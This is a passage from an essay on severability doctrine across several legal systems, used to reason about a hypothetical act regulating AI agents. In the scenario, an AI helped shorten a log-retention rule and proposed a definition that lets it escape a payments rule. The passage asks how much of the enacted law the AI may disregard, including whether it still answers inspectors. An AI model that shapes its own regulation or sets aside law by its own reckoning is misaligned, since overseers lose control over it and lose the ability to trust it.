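| Private people operating or promoting betting under state law | Congress meant this ban to work together with the ban on states, and alone it would forbid betting only where a state allowed it |
| Advertising | Congress rarely bans advertising on its own |

The majority began with small units, "license" and "authorize," which are two verbs in a list of six. It still left nothing in the law enforceable, because it used each removal as a reason for the next.

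Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that the first of these steps was mistaken. Alito's majority had assumed that private betting would become lawful once states could authorise it, but the federal ban on private betting was valid and would have kept it illegal. If so, Congress had no reason to give up its ban on state-run betting, and the later steps no longer followed.

The Harvard Law Review's comment adds three criticisms. First, the majority asked whether the remaining law would fit with other federal gambling laws, but the operability test requires only that it could function. Congress also intended the mismatch, since it had wanted to override the states on sports betting from the start. Second, the majority had little evidence of what Congress would have wanted and treated this as a reason to strike down more, although the test requires the opposite. Third, it considered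 the bans one by one, without asking whether Congress would have preferred all of them together to no statute.

Alito's reasoning had some basis in the doctrine. The law professor Michael Dorf, in *Whither Severability After Murphy v NCAA*, gives the example of a penalty for breaking a rule. If the rule is invalid, the penalty should go too, since no sensible legislature wants to punish people for breaking a rule they had no duty to obey. Alito thought it about as implausible that Congress wanted the other betting bans on their own. Still, Dorf thinks Ginsburg's approach was much closer to the earlier cases, and the requirement that Congress's contrary intent be evident supports him.

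*Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020) had the opposite result. Congress had banned many automated phone calls in 1991, and in 2015 it added an exception for calls to collect debts backed by the government. The exception raised a free speech problem because the law now allowed calls on one subject and banned them on others. The political consultants who sued wanted the whole ban struck down so that they could make automated calls. The Court accepted their constitutional argument, but it removed only the exception and kept the ban, so they still could not make the calls.

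The history of the robocall law made the intent question fairly easy. Congress had enacted the ban without the exception in 1991 and had left it that way for 24 years, so nobody had to imagine whether it would do so. In *Murphy* the bans had all passed together. The example act contains provisions of both kinds. Section 2 changed an older rule that the legislature had once enacted without the AI's help, whereas s4 created an inspectorate that had never existed on its own. (In *Barr* the defect lay in the combination of the ban and the exception, which is a complication that comes up later.)

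### Severability clauses

A legislature can include a severability clause, such as s5 of the example act, to keep the rest of a statute in force if part of it fails. In *Alaska Airlines* the Supreme Court treated such a clause as creating a presumption, which only strong evidence of a contrary intention can overcome. Judges draw no conclusion from the absence of a clause.

An inseverability clause makes one provision invalid if a court strikes down another. Dorf imagines a state that taxes coal and tar-sands oil to reduce carbon emissions. Most of the coal comes from inside the state and nearly all the oil from outside it. Legislators worry that a court will strike down the oil tax for discriminating against other states, which would leave their own coal producers at a disadvantage. They can prevent that disadvantage by providing that the coal tax applies only if the oil tax does.

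Judges have increasingly treated these clauses as binding law rather than as evidence of what legislators wanted. The consultants in *Barr* objected that the clause dated from 1934, long before both the ban and the exception. Justice Brett Kavanaugh answered that a severability clause applies according to its terms regardless of when Congress enacted it. His opinion explained the result but was a plurality, meaning that fewer than half of the justices joined all of it. Baude welcomes the reasoning. A boilerplate clause from 1934 would be very weak evidence of what legislators intended in 2015, but if it is law, it governs later additions to the act just as a general definition would.

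The exact wording of an inseverability clause matters more on this view. Baude points out that Congress can make the clause take effect when a provision is unconstitutional or, more commonly, when a court finds that it is. The choice can affect when the tied provision stops applying and whether officials may act before any court has ruled.

Texas passed an abortion statute with a severability clause that made every provision, every word and every application severable from the rest. An application is the use of a rule in a particular situation, so a rule on clinics could be invalid for a clinic in one town and valid for a clinic in another. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Hellerstedt* (2016), the Supreme Court struck down the challenged provisions of that statute entirely, without considering each application separately.

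The Court relied on a warning from *United States v. Reese*, an 1875 civil rights case. The judges in that case thought it dangerous for a legislature to "set a net large enough to catch all possible offenders" and let the courts decide whom to release, because the courts would then be doing the legislature's work. Baude thinks this objection is confused, because the Texas legislature had decided to regulate as much as the Constitution allowed, and deciding what the Constitution allows is a court's ordinary job. He accepts that such a law may sometimes be too vague for people to know what it requires of them.

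*Hellerstedt* is now weak authority for ignoring a fine-grained severability clause. When the Court overruled its main abortion precedents in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), the majority complained that the abortion cases had departed from the ordinary rules on severability. But a clause that makes every application of a law severable still creates a practical problem, because people may need many lawsuits to find out which applications are valid.

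### Declining to apply a law

Some scholars argue that courts do not remove anything from a statute when they find part of it unconstitutional. In their view, the Constitution displaces a statute only to the extent that the two conflict, and a judge who finds a conflict declines to apply the statute in the case at hand. Kevin Walsh set out this view in *Partial Unconstitutionality* (2010), and John Harrison developed related arguments in *Severability, Remedies, and Constitutional Adjudication* (2014).

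Baude turns this idea into a procedure. The judge first disregards the statute wherever applying it would violate the Constitution, then applies all the remaining valid law, including fallback law, which governs once a provision is disregarded. For Baude, fallback law includes severability and inseverability clauses, as well as any substitute rule that Congress has enacted in case another rule fails. In his view, the judge should not ask what Congress would have wanted. If Congress wants two provisions to apply only together, it can enact an inseverability clause.

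This would change the results of some cases. The ban on private betting in *Murphy* would presumably have survived, because the majority pointed to no enacted text that made it depend on the ban that applied to states. Baude also thinks the operability test adds almost nothing, because a judge could not apply a provision that cannot operate without an invalid one.

Baude's case is partly historical. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), the Court refused to use a power that one section of the Judiciary Act gave it, because the Constitution did not allow it that power, but it went on applying the section in other cases. Baude looked at all twelve decisions that a leading database lists as recognising constitutional limits on federal statutes before 1850, and found none in which the Court threw out the valid remainder of a law. For example, Congress had let federal courts hear any case with a foreigner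 as a party. In *Mossman v. Higginson* (1800), the Court limited this to disputes between a foreigner and a citizen, as the Constitution required, and left the rest of the grant in force. State courts began to strike down valid provisions along with invalid ones only around 1850, and the Supreme Court followed in *Reese*.

Twelve cases are a small sample. In most of them the judges didn't explicitly discuss severability, and in one, from 1794, the Court gave no written reasons. The cases show that courts managed without the intent test for several decades, but not that judges had considered the test and rejected it.

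Current practice also gives Baude some support. Courts that want to protect people outside the lawsuit have issued national injunctions, which forbid the government to enforce a law against anyone. These injunctions would presumably be unnecessary if a lower court's ruling that a statute is unconstitutional erased the statute for everyone.

### Thomas's objections and Dorf's reply

Justice Clarence Thomas (2018) relied on Walsh and Harrison in his separate opinion in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association*. He joined Alito's majority because nobody in the case had asked for a different test, but he thought the Court should reconsider the test.

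He objected most strongly to the search for hypothetical intent. Congress doesn't normally pass a statute expecting a court to strike down part of it, so it probably had no intention about what should happen then. Judges who look for one are likely to substitute their own view of the best statute. He argued that even if they could discover what legislators would have wanted, it would not be law, because an intention left out of the text has not been passed by both houses and presented to the President.

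Thomas also objected that severability lets courts rule on provisions that nobody in the case has standing to challenge. To have standing, a plaintiff must have suffered or face some harm from what they are challenging. Under the current test, a plaintiff harmed by one provision could obtain a ruling that invalidates a dozen others that never affected them.

Dorf replied that courts always sever, whether or not they notice it. If they didn't, a single unconstitutional clause would bring down the entire statute book. The Court in *Marbury* kept the rest of the section and the rest of the act without any discussion. So Dorf thinks it is a mistake to ask whether to sever, because the real question is where. He would presume that invalid provisions and applications are severable unless there is one of four reasons to think otherwise:

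- A constitutional rule forbids severing them.
- The statute contains an inseverability clause.
- The text or structure links the parts so closely that one makes no sense without the other.
- Very clear evidence shows that the legislature would not have wanted the rest to stand.

Thomas's argument about hypothetical intent counts only against the last of these. Dorf finds the argument mostly sound but thinks it supports using the doctrine more cautiously rather than abolishing it.

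Dorf is less impressed by the argument about standing. Sometimes the plaintiff is challenging both provisions, as New Jersey partly was. And although American courts formally decide only disputes between the parties, the Supreme Court chooses nearly all of its cases to settle questions that matter to many other people. Dorf also notes that Thomas's objections would in practice lead a court to keep the remaining provisions, at least until someone affected by them sued, even though Thomas had just joined an opinion that struck them all down.

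For the question of how much an AI should disregard, the two men's views are closer than they appear. Both would leave more of a statute standing than the majority in *Murphy* did, and neither would trust a guess about what legislators wanted without very strong evidence. Dorf is also cautious because he suspects that justices who think a law is clearly unconstitutional tend to find the rest of it inseverable, while justices who like the law tend to save as much as they can. A test that depends on imagining what legislators would have chosen makes it easy for justices to do this.

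### Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court's June 2026 ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* raises the question of the legislative bargain on a much larger scale. In 1914 Congress created the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, and allowed the President to dismiss its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court held that this limit on dismissal is unconstitutional because the commission exercises executive power and the President must be able to remove those who use that power for him.

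The commission has lost its removal protection but still has its powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes the old arrangement as a bargain in which Congress delegated great power on condition that the commission was independent. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, asked in a separate opinion whether Congress would have delegated so much power if it had known that the President would come to control it. Courts ask essentially the same question about a legislative veto under the *Alaska Airlines* test.

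Gorsuch's answer was "maybe", but "very possibly not". Congress has also given broad powers to agencies whose heads the President could always dismiss, which suggests that independence was not essential. But several scholars have concluded that Congress would not have created some powerful agencies without that independence. The commission now draws its powers from more than 80 statutes, and the intent test would in principle require a separate guess about each, so historical research is unlikely to produce one clear answer.

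Courts often assume that a legislature can pass a new law if it dislikes the result of severing a provision. The Congressional Research Service lists several ways for Congress to respond, including taking back some of the commission's powers. But Gorsuch pointed out that a President would probably veto a bill that reduced presidential power, so Congress might need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override the veto. Severing a provision can therefore let one side of an old bargain keep its benefits while the other side has no realistic way to renegotiate.

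The same could happen with s4 of the example act, the inspectorate that legislators added in exchange for votes for s2. If the AI disregarded s4 but kept the shorter retention period, it would keep the part of the deal that suited it and drop the concession that secured the votes.

### What carries over to an AI

An AI that discounts s2 acts much like a judge does on Baude's account. It leaves s2 out when working out its own duties, but s2 stays on the statute book. The law therefore offers a respectable model for disregarding a rule without claiming to repeal it.

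An AI's reason for disregarding a provision is very different from a judge's, though. Judges decline to apply a statute because its content conflicts with higher law, and in the example act no higher law forbids a retention period of 12 months. The objection to s2 is that the AI helped to bring it about, which would be true even if 12 months were an excellent choice. Baude's judges must apply every valid law, including those they dislike, so they would have to apply s2. An AI that discounts s2 needs some other authority, such as a rule from its designers.

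Baude mentions that a constitution could prohibit enforcing laws that legislators passed with a certain kind of intent. A law's history would then matter as well as its content. This comes closer to discounting, but a court applying such a prohibition would treat the law as unenforceable against anyone in the same position, while an AI that discounts a law accepts that it binds everyone else.

The difference between content and origin also affects how much to disregard. A statute can conflict with higher law in some situations and not others, and judges can disregard it only where it conflicts. If a ban on demonstrations violated free speech in public parks but not in hospital wards, they would decline to apply it in parks. An AI's influence usually isn't confined to particular situations. The committee wrote one number into s2, and the AI affected that number equally wherever s2 applies.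 So the natural unit to disregard on Baude's account is a single application of the statute, but that gives an AI much less guidance than it gives judges.

A court and an AI would also have to ask different hypothetical questions. Suppose a court held that s1, the new definition of "agent", was unconstitutional. Under the intent test, the court would ask whether legislators would have passed the rest of the act without s1. An AI deciding whether it influenced s1 has to ask whether legislators would have passed s1 without the AI. If another member had already drafted the same definition and had the votes for it, the AI's answer could change from no to yes, but the court's answer would stay the same.

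The presumption in favour of keeping the rest of the statute seems to carry over best to an AI. Courts adopted it because they should not undo more of a legislature's work than necessary. That reason is at least as strong when the whole act is valid and the AI objects to only part of it. Under this presumption, an AI that discounted s2 would still report incidents under s3 and answer inspectors under s4, unless it had strong evidence that those sections were part of the same influence. Requiring that evidence would also leave less room for convenient guesses, which matter more here because the AI, unlike a judge, is deciding its own duties.

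If a severability clause is evidence of what legislators wanted, s5 suggests that they valued s3 and s4 for their own sake, and an AI could take that into account. But if the clause is simply law, s5 doesn't affect what the AI should do, because discounting leaves every section valid.

A legislature could remove this doubt by enacting a clause that states which parts of an act an AI should disregard if the AI turns out to have influenced one of them. An AI that follows the law could then apply an enacted rule instead of reasoning by analogy. But drafters often copy such clauses from earlier bills or ask an AI for standard wording. If the AI that has to apply this clause also supplied its wording, the clause would itself be an influenced provision, and the AI would have to decide whether to disregard it.

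## How do courts in other countries decide whether a part can be cut out?

American judges who apply the intent test have to guess what legislators would have done without the invalid part. English judges try to avoid that guess by looking at the text and what remains of it once that part is removed. Their main authority is *DPP v Hutchinson* (1990), a House of Lords case about trespass at a military airbase.

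### The Greenham Common byelaws

In 1985 the Secretary of State for Defence made byelaws that barred everyone from entering the Greenham Common airbase without permission. He made them under an 1892 act that let him keep people off military land but did not let him restrict rights of common (old rights to use land that belongs to someone else). At Greenham, 62 people held such rights, including rights to take gravel and firewood and to graze 90 animals. The byelaws made no exception for these commoners, so the minister had exceeded his powers.

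Magistrates convicted Georgina Smith, who lived at the women's peace camp there, and Jean Hutchinson of entering the base. Neither was a commoner, so the question was whether courts could still enforce the ban against them. The Divisional Court thought they could, because it was satisfied that a minister who had noticed the limit on his powers would have banned everyone except the commoners. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, disagreed and allowed the women's appeals.

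Lord Bridge, who gave the main judgment, distinguished two tests. A law is textually severable if a court can ignore a clause, phrase or single word and the rest is still grammatical and coherent. Lawyers call this the blue pencil test. A law is substantially severable if the rest is "essentially unchanged in its legislative purpose, operation and effect".

Older English cases required a law to pass both tests. Lord Bridge relaxed this, partly because of *Dunkley v Evans* (1981). A minister had banned herring fishing in an area of sea, but 0.8% of it lay off Northern Ireland, where he had no power to ban it. The order defined the area by coordinates, so there were no words to strike out, but striking down the whole order would have absurdly allowed fishing in the other 99.2%. Lord Bridge accepted that judges may narrow a rule like this without deleting any words if its purpose and effect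 stay substantially the same.

The Greenham ban still failed. No words in it referred to commoners, so judges had nothing to delete. Adding an exception for commoners would have changed the nature of the ban. Its purpose was to keep a working airbase secure, and the exception would have given commoners and their animals free access to every part of the base.

For the substantial test, Lord Bridge borrowed the Australian judges' question of whether the law without its invalid parts would be "substantially a different law". An Australian chief justice had argued in 1910 that people can't say for certain what they would have done in circumstances that never arose, let alone what others would have done. Lord Bridge also refused to consider a ministry official's letter saying that the byelaws would not affect rights of common. He inferred the byelaws' purpose only from their text and the situation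 at the base. An AI following the same approach could use drafting logs to help find the provisions it had influenced, but not to decide what else to disregard.

Lord Lowry agreed with the result but preferred the older rule. He worried that ministers would enact whatever they liked if the worst a court would do was bring them back within their powers. The same worry applies to an AI that would lose only the clauses someone managed to trace to it.

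### Applying the two tests to s1 and s2

These English cases concern rules that ministers and local authorities make under powers from Parliament, and in each case the rule-maker had exceeded those powers. They therefore apply to an AI's influence on a statute only by analogy.

In the version of s1 used earlier, an agent is "a software system that acts for a person, other than a system that another AI system supervises". A judge could strike out everything after the comma and leave a grammatical definition, so the exclusion is textually severable. Whether it is substantially severable depends on how many systems it excludes. If few software agents work under another AI's supervision, removing the exclusion would change the act about as little as removing a small patch of sea changed the herring order. If most do, the act would regulate far more systems than the legislature voted to regulate,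 which would make it a substantially different law.

Section 2 reads "An agent must keep action logs for at least 12 months." Here the blue pencil is no help.

| Words struck out | What is left |
|---|---|
| "12" | An ungrammatical sentence |
| "at least" | A duty to keep logs for 12 months, with the AI's influence intact |
| "for at least 12 months" | A duty to keep logs with no stated end, which nobody proposed |
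| All of s2 | No trace of the committee's decision to stop at 12 months instead of 6 |

The AI led the legislature to shorten the period in s2, which was 24 months in the old law and is 12 in the new one. No word in s2 expresses that reduction, so the textual test fails for anything smaller than the whole section. Lord Bridge quoted an Australian judge who said that when good and bad provisions are "wrapped up in the same word or expression", both must go. The number 12 is such an expression, because it reflects both the AI's wish for a shorter period and the committee's refusal to shorten it as much as the AI wanted.

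The result also depends on how the drafter worded the clause. If the committee had written "for at least 24 months, reduced by 12 months", the duty would be identical, but a judge could strike out the last four words and restore the old period. It would be strange for the extent of an AI's duties to depend on such a choice of wording, particularly if the AI might have suggested it.

Judges narrowed the herring order without deleting words, but under Lord Bridge's test the AI could not similarly read "12" as "24". He would allow that only if the purpose and effect of s2 stayed the same, and restoring 24 months would undo the only change s2 made. The smallest unit that both tests allow the AI to disregard is therefore the whole of s2, and the other sections still work as before without it.

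### A new rule and the repeal of the old one

The European Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, dealt with a closely related problem in *France v Parliament and Council* (2005). Under a 1993 directive, a ban on selling cosmetics with ingredients tested on animals was due to start in 1998, but the European Commission postponed it twice. In 2003 a new directive deleted that ban and replaced it with a more detailed set of bans, which countries would phase in over up to ten years. France asked the Court to annul the new bans but leave the deletion in place. If France had won, neither the old ban nor the new ones would have applied.

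The Court of Justice of the European Union can annul part of an EU act only if the part is severable, and a part is not severable if removing it would alter the substance of the act. Article 264 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides only that the Court shall declare "the act concerned" void, and does not mention parts. In a case brought by France, the Court held that the new bans and the deletion of the old one formed a single unit, and it dismissed the case because France had challenged only half of it.

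The European Parliament had argued that the text was a hard-won compromise and that the deletion would never have passed without the new bans. The Court instead reasoned mostly that the old and new rules partly had the same aim and could not coexist, so the repeal was a consequence of the new rule. It acknowledged an earlier ruling that whether a part can be cut out is an objective question and does not depend on what the law-makers intended politically.

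This reasoning suits s2 better than the blue-pencil test does. If the AI disregarded the 12-month rule but accepted that the 24-month rule had been repealed, it would have no duty to keep logs. On the Court's approach, the new period and the repeal of the old one are accepted or disregarded together, so the unit includes the reduction from 24 months to 12.

EU judges can also remove very small parts of a law. In *Case C-19/23* (2025), Denmark asked the European Court of Justice to annul an entire directive on minimum wages, arguing that the EU has no power to regulate pay. An Advocate General, who advises the Court, recommended doing so, but the judges annulled only one paragraph and two sentence fragments. The paragraph had required governments to consider at least four economic indicators, including purchasing power and productivity, when they assessed their minimum wages. One of the fragments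 was a cross-reference to that paragraph, so the Court had to cut the text in two places to remove one rule.

The article *The Pay Exclusion, Procedural Competence, and the Limits of Social Constitutionalism* describes the directive as a great political compromise, with some clauses that were needed to get it adopted. The Court still kept most of it. So in EU law, a compromise does not by itself make an act indivisible.

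### Canada and India

Canadian judges pay more attention to what the legislature would have accepted. A law that conflicts with Canada's constitution loses force only "to the extent of the inconsistency." Department of Justice Canada's *Section 52(1) of the Constitution Act, 1982* explains that judges can sever words or "read down" a law, limiting its reach regardless of its wording. But in *Schachter v. Canada* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada warned that if the rest of a law is "inextricably bound up" with the invalid part, severing that part can intrude on the legislature's role more than striking down the whole law.

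Alexi's *What is the test for severance under the doctrine of severance?* quotes a passage from *Schachter* that makes the test more precise. Judges remove the invalid part and anything else they cannot safely assume the legislature would have enacted without it. When in doubt, they remove more, whereas American judges who follow *Alaska Airlines* keep more. In the example act, this matters most for s4, the inspectorate that secured votes for s2. An AI that disregarded s2 could not safely assume that s4 would have passed without s2, so it would also have to disregard s4 and would no longer answer inspectors.

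According to the Department of Justice Canada, judges should also avoid "ad hoc choices from a variety of options". An AI would make such a choice if it tried to work out which period the committee would have chosen without the AI's proposal. The committee might have kept 24 months or settled on 18, and nothing in the act shows which.

The leading Indian case is the Supreme Court's *R. M. D. Chamarbaugwalla vs The Union Of India* (1957). According to LawFoyer's *R.M.D.CHAMARBAUGWALLA vs. THE UNION OF INDIA*, promoters of prize competitions objected that a 1955 act's definition of "prize competition" covered contests of skill as well as gambling. The Court upheld the act for gambling competitions and listed rules on severability, which it took from American cases. The first rule, reproduced in Tax Management India's *Doctrine of Severability*, is that the legislature's intention decides whether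 a part can be cut out.

The magazine Swarajya reprints two more of the rules. Judges must strike down the whole law if they could enforce the remaining text only by altering it, because altering it would amount to making law. To find the legislature's intention, they may consider the law's history, object, title and preamble.

The rule against alterations leads to the same result for s2 as the English tests, since changing 12 to 24 is an alteration. But the rule on history would admit evidence that Lord Bridge excluded. If committee papers showed that members agreed to s4 in order to get s2, an Indian judge could treat the two as a package. If the papers showed that most members wanted inspectors anyway, the judge could keep s4. In 1963 the Supreme Court of India struck down a clause in brackets and kept the rest of its section, because the section did not form an integrated scheme. The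 exclusion in s1 is a similar clause.

### South Africa and Malaysia

In *Coetzee v Government of the Republic of South Africa* (1995), South Africa's Constitutional Court put more weight on the law's purpose. A statute on debt collection let magistrates imprison people for unpaid debts. It was meant for people who refused to pay, but it also applied to people who could not. The judges first asked whether they could separate the invalid provisions from the rest, then whether the rest would still achieve the statute's main objective.

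The Court could not remove only the rules that failed to distinguish the two groups of debtors, because it would then have had to write detailed new rules. So it removed imprisonment altogether. Creditors could still seize property or claim part of a debtor's wages, and the statute still worked as a system for collecting debts. Because the Court was removing a policy wherever it appeared in the text, it had to delete four whole sections, several paragraphs and some phrases in other sections. An AI whose proposal ended up in several sections could likewise disregard all of those pieces together.

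This test is difficult to apply because the main objective can be described in more than one way. If the example act's objective is to regulate AI agents, the act still achieves it without s1 and s2, but if the objective is to lighten the regulation of AI agents, removing those sections defeats it. The English substantial test has the same difficulty. It is probably worse for a statute than for a byelaw, because one minister made the Greenham byelaws for one airbase, whereas the members who voted for the example act may have wanted different things from it.

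In *Nik Elin v Kelantan* (2024), two women challenged 18 provisions of an Islamic criminal code enacted by the Malaysian state of Kelantan. Malaysia's Federal Court examined each provision separately. By eight votes to one, it held that 16 were invalid because they dealt with general criminal law, which only the federal Parliament may make. It left the other two in force, which covered giving away a child to a non-Muslim or a morally reprehensible Muslim, and words capable of breaking the peace.

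This works well where each provision creates a separate offence, since a court can remove a rule on false documents without affecting a rule on giving away children. For the same reason, an AI could easily consider s3, the duty to report incidents, on its own. It could not consider s1 on its own, because s1 defines who counts as an agent and every other duty in the act depends on that definition.

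### What the courts share and how their units differ

All of these courts are willing to remove only part of an act, and the judges who discuss rewriting are wary of it. The courts differ most over what else must be removed with the defective part. No court has applied these tests to a law that an AI influenced, so the last column below is an inference from the tests.

| Approach | What judges ask about the rest | If the AI disregards s2, must it still obey s4? |
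|---|---|---|
| England | Is it substantially the same law? | Yes, because judges don't speculate about bargains |
| European Union | Is the substance of the act unaltered? | Probably, because inspectors can work without s2 |
| South Africa | Does it still achieve the main objective? | Yes, if the objective is to regulate agents |
| India | Did the legislature intend it to stand alone? | It depends on the history of the bargain |
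| Canada | Can judges safely assume the legislature would have passed it? | Probably not |

The size of the part that judges remove also varies. With the blue pencil, judges strike out words. The European Court treated a new rule and a repeal as one unit, and the South African court removed a policy from every place where it appeared. Judges can also divide a rule by the situations it covers. Lord Lowry described an Irish case, *Cassidy v Minister for Industry and Commerce* (1978), in which a minister had fixed maximum drink prices without distinguishing lounge bars from public bars. The minister could set prices for lounge bars, but not in a way that discriminated unfairly, and the Irish Supreme Court held that applying these orders to them went beyond his powers. There were no words to strike out, so the court used what it called "horizontal severance", keeping the orders in force for public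 bars but making them inoperative for lounge bars.

An AI that discounts s2 already does something similar, because it accepts the 12-month rule for other agents while keeping its own logs for 24 months. Horizontal severance is therefore a good description of whom discounting affects, but it doesn't settle how many of the act's other sections the AI should disregard along with s2.

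## When does the way a law was made count against it, and can rewriting cure the defect?

In the severability cases, judges objected to what a law provided or found that its makers had no power to make it. An AI that discounts a law it influenced is objecting to the law's origin, and judges are usually reluctant to hold that against a law.

### Refusals to look behind a statute

In 1795 Georgia's legislature sold about 35 million acres of land to four companies for a penny and a half an acre. The companies had bribed every voting member but one, according to the historian Leonard Levy's encyclopedia article on *Fletcher v. Peck*, the lawsuit that followed. The next legislature repealed the sale, but investors had already resold much of the land. One buyer sued the man who had sold to him, arguing that the bribes made the original sale void.

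In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), Chief Justice John Marshall of the U.S. Supreme Court held that if a legislature had the power to pass an act, and the act had the proper form, a court could not treat it as void in a private lawsuit because some members had impure motives. He thought it would be "indecent in the extreme" for the Court to investigate a state's corruption in order to settle a quarrel over a contract. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, he also thought it unfair to punish innocent purchasers for what legislators had done. Marshall also asked how a judge would draw the line, including whether undue influence would count as well as bribery and how many members it would have to affect.

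Judges are just as unwilling to check whether a legislature followed its own procedure. In *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892), importers objected to a tariff act because the copy the President signed lacked a section that both houses had apparently passed. The Supreme Court refused to compare the act with the congressional journals. Under its enrolled bill rule, the signatures of the two presiding officers on the final copy settle what Congress passed.

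Most of the reasons for these refusals don't apply to discounting. No purchaser loses land if the AI still keeps its logs for 24 months, and no court has to accuse a legislature of corruption. The AI can consult drafting logs and committee papers without breaking the enrolled bill rule, because it doesn't need to deny that s2 is law. But Marshall's question about where to draw the line is as hard for an AI as it was for him, since legislators receive suggestions from many people and nearly every law is shaped in part by someone's influence.

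### The exception for discriminatory purpose

American judges examine the motives behind a law when someone alleges that its makers intended to discriminate. The main test comes from *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), in which a Chicago suburb refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The Supreme Court held that challengers must prove a discriminatory purpose, and that a heavier burden on one race is usually not enough. Their evidence may include a pattern of effects that is hard to explain otherwise, the history of the decision, departures from normal procedure, meeting minutes, and statements by the decision-makers. The challengers in that case failed to prove such a purpose.

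An unusual procedure is weak evidence by itself. *Cleansing Animus* (Araiza 2023) discusses the legal scholar Michael Selmi's point that carelessness, ordinary corruption or a powerful interest group could also explain it. An unusual procedure suggests racial discrimination only where there is already a history of such discrimination. The same caution applies to an AI looking for its own influence. If the legislature rushed s1 through without a hearing, the AI's proposal may not have been the cause.

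*Hunter v. Underwood* (1985) shows what successful challengers have to prove. Alabama's constitution of 1901 took the vote away from people convicted of "any crime involving moral turpitude", and the delegates who wrote it had chosen crimes that they thought Black people committed more often. The Supreme Court used two steps:

1. The challengers must show that racial discrimination was a substantial or motivating factor in the provision's enactment.
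2. If they succeed, the state must show that the provision would have passed without that factor.

The challengers had plenty of evidence of racist motive from the convention itself, and Alabama could not show that the provision would have passed anyway. By the 1980s courts had removed some of the most blatantly racist items from the list of crimes, such as interracial marriage, and the remaining crimes were acceptable grounds for taking away the vote. The Court still struck the provision down, because removing some items had not changed the reason for choosing the others. But it expressly left open whether the provision would be valid if Alabama enacted it again without the racist motive.

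An AI could adapt these two steps to its own influence. The AI's proposal was clearly a substantial factor in s2, because the committee was rewriting that proposal. The AI would then treat s2 as influenced unless it had evidence that the legislature would have adopted 12 months anyway. This default seems right because the AI gains from the shorter period, and without the default it could also gain from gaps in the records.

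### Whose purpose counts

An AI's draft becomes law only if people vote for it, and they may have reasons the AI never thought of. An appeals court faced a similar problem in a dispute over an Arizona law on collecting other voters' ballots. It held that other people had used legislators as "cat's paws", though it did not find that most legislators had voted for the law in order to discriminate. The term comes from employment law and describes someone who unwittingly serves another person's purpose, such as an unbiased manager whom a biased supervisor persuades to dismiss an employee.

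The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this use of the idea in *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021). A supervisor is the employer's agent, but legislators are not agents of a bill's sponsor or supporters, and they have a duty to use their own judgement. The majority called it "insulting to suggest that they are mere dupes or tools".

Suppose the AI proposed s1 to escape the rule on payments, while members voted for it because they thought systems under another AI's supervision were already safe. Under the Court's reasoning, the AI's motive is not the legislature's, so s1 would pass a test based on motive. But the AI would still have influenced s1, since members might never have considered such a definition otherwise. The case for discounting s1 therefore has to rest on its dependence on the AI and on the AI's interest in the result, not on a claim that anyone acted in bad faith.

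*Brnovich* also suggests an objection to discounting. If legislators adopted the AI's draft for their own reasons, the law is theirs, and an AI that disregards it seems to treat them as dupes. But conflict-of-interest rules often stop people from benefiting from a decision they helped to make, even when everyone else involved was honest. An AI can discount s1 on the same ground without implying that the legislators were dupes. The Court was also describing what legislators have a duty to do, which doesn't establish that they actually thought about s1 for themselves. An AI has less reason than a court to presume that they did.

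### Can a later vote cure the defect?

A law's origin can stop mattering. Hayashi (2023), in *The End and the Beginning of Animus*, gives the example of minimum wage laws, which some people once supported on eugenic grounds. Nobody now defends them on those grounds or thinks this history makes them illegitimate. Courts agree that a legislature can adopt an old policy for better reasons, but they disagree about what this requires.

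The most relevant dispute is over section 241 of Mississippi's constitution, because judges disagreed about how much of the text a later vote had cured. The section lists crimes for which people lose the right to vote. In 1890 an openly white supremacist convention chose nine crimes that its delegates associated with Black people, including theft, arson and forgery, and left out murder and rape. In 1950 voters approved an amendment that removed burglary, and in 1968 they approved another that added murder and rape. Each ballot printed the whole section as it would read after the amendment, and voters could choose only "For Amendment" or "Against Amendment".

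In *Cotton v. Fordice* (1998), two men without a lawyer challenged the list. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Mississippi, held that each amendment had replaced the previous version and that the list was therefore free of its racist origin. All 17 of the court's judges reconsidered the question in *Harness v. Watson* (2022). Roy Harness had lost the right to vote because of a forgery conviction, and Kamal Karriem because of an embezzlement conviction. They challenged only the eight crimes that remained from 1890 and accepted the addition of murder and rape.

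Ten judges upheld the list. They reasoned that the 1968 vote was the one that mattered, that voters had approved the full text, and that the 1890 version no longer existed. Harness and Karriem had conceded that there was little reason to think discrimination motivated the amendments. The majority also thought it "radically prescriptive" to require a separate vote on every crime, since that would force states to redesign how they amend their constitutions.

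The majority also relied on later events. Between 1984 and 1986, a multiracial task force reviewed Mississippi's election law and held public hearings across the state. The task force discussed extending the list to all felonies, and a legislative committee recommended adding nearly all of them, but the legislature did not change the list. The majority treated this as strong evidence that Mississippi would have adopted the same list without any racial motive.

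Judge James Graves, writing for five of the seven dissenters, argued that nobody had voted on the eight crimes since 1890, because they would have stayed on the list whether the 1968 amendment passed or failed. He compared the vote to a city building a wall and later asking residents whether to make it a foot shorter. Their answer would show what they think about the height, but not whether they want a wall. Graves had once cited *Cotton* with approval but later decided that it rested on a false premise. Judge Jennifer Elrod agreed that the state had not re-enacted the old list, because voters never had the option of removing it.

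Graves also objected that, even if 1968 was the right date, the majority had ignored how hostile Mississippi's voters and legislators were to civil rights at the time. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, as Judge Edith Jones noted in a later opinion on the same list.

The majority treated a vote on a section as covering everything in it, while Graves treated it as covering only the items the vote could change. An AI that adopted the majority's view would have to give up discounting altogether, because every statute passes by a vote on its full text. The final vote on the example act would cure s1 and s2 at once, however much the AI had shaped them.

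Graves's view suits an AI better, but the example act differs from section 241 in one way. A vote against the Mississippi amendment left the old racist list in force, while a vote against the example act would have left in force the 24-month rule, which the AI had no part in. Members therefore had a real way to reject s2, but only by giving up s3 and s4 as well.

### When someone else redraws the text

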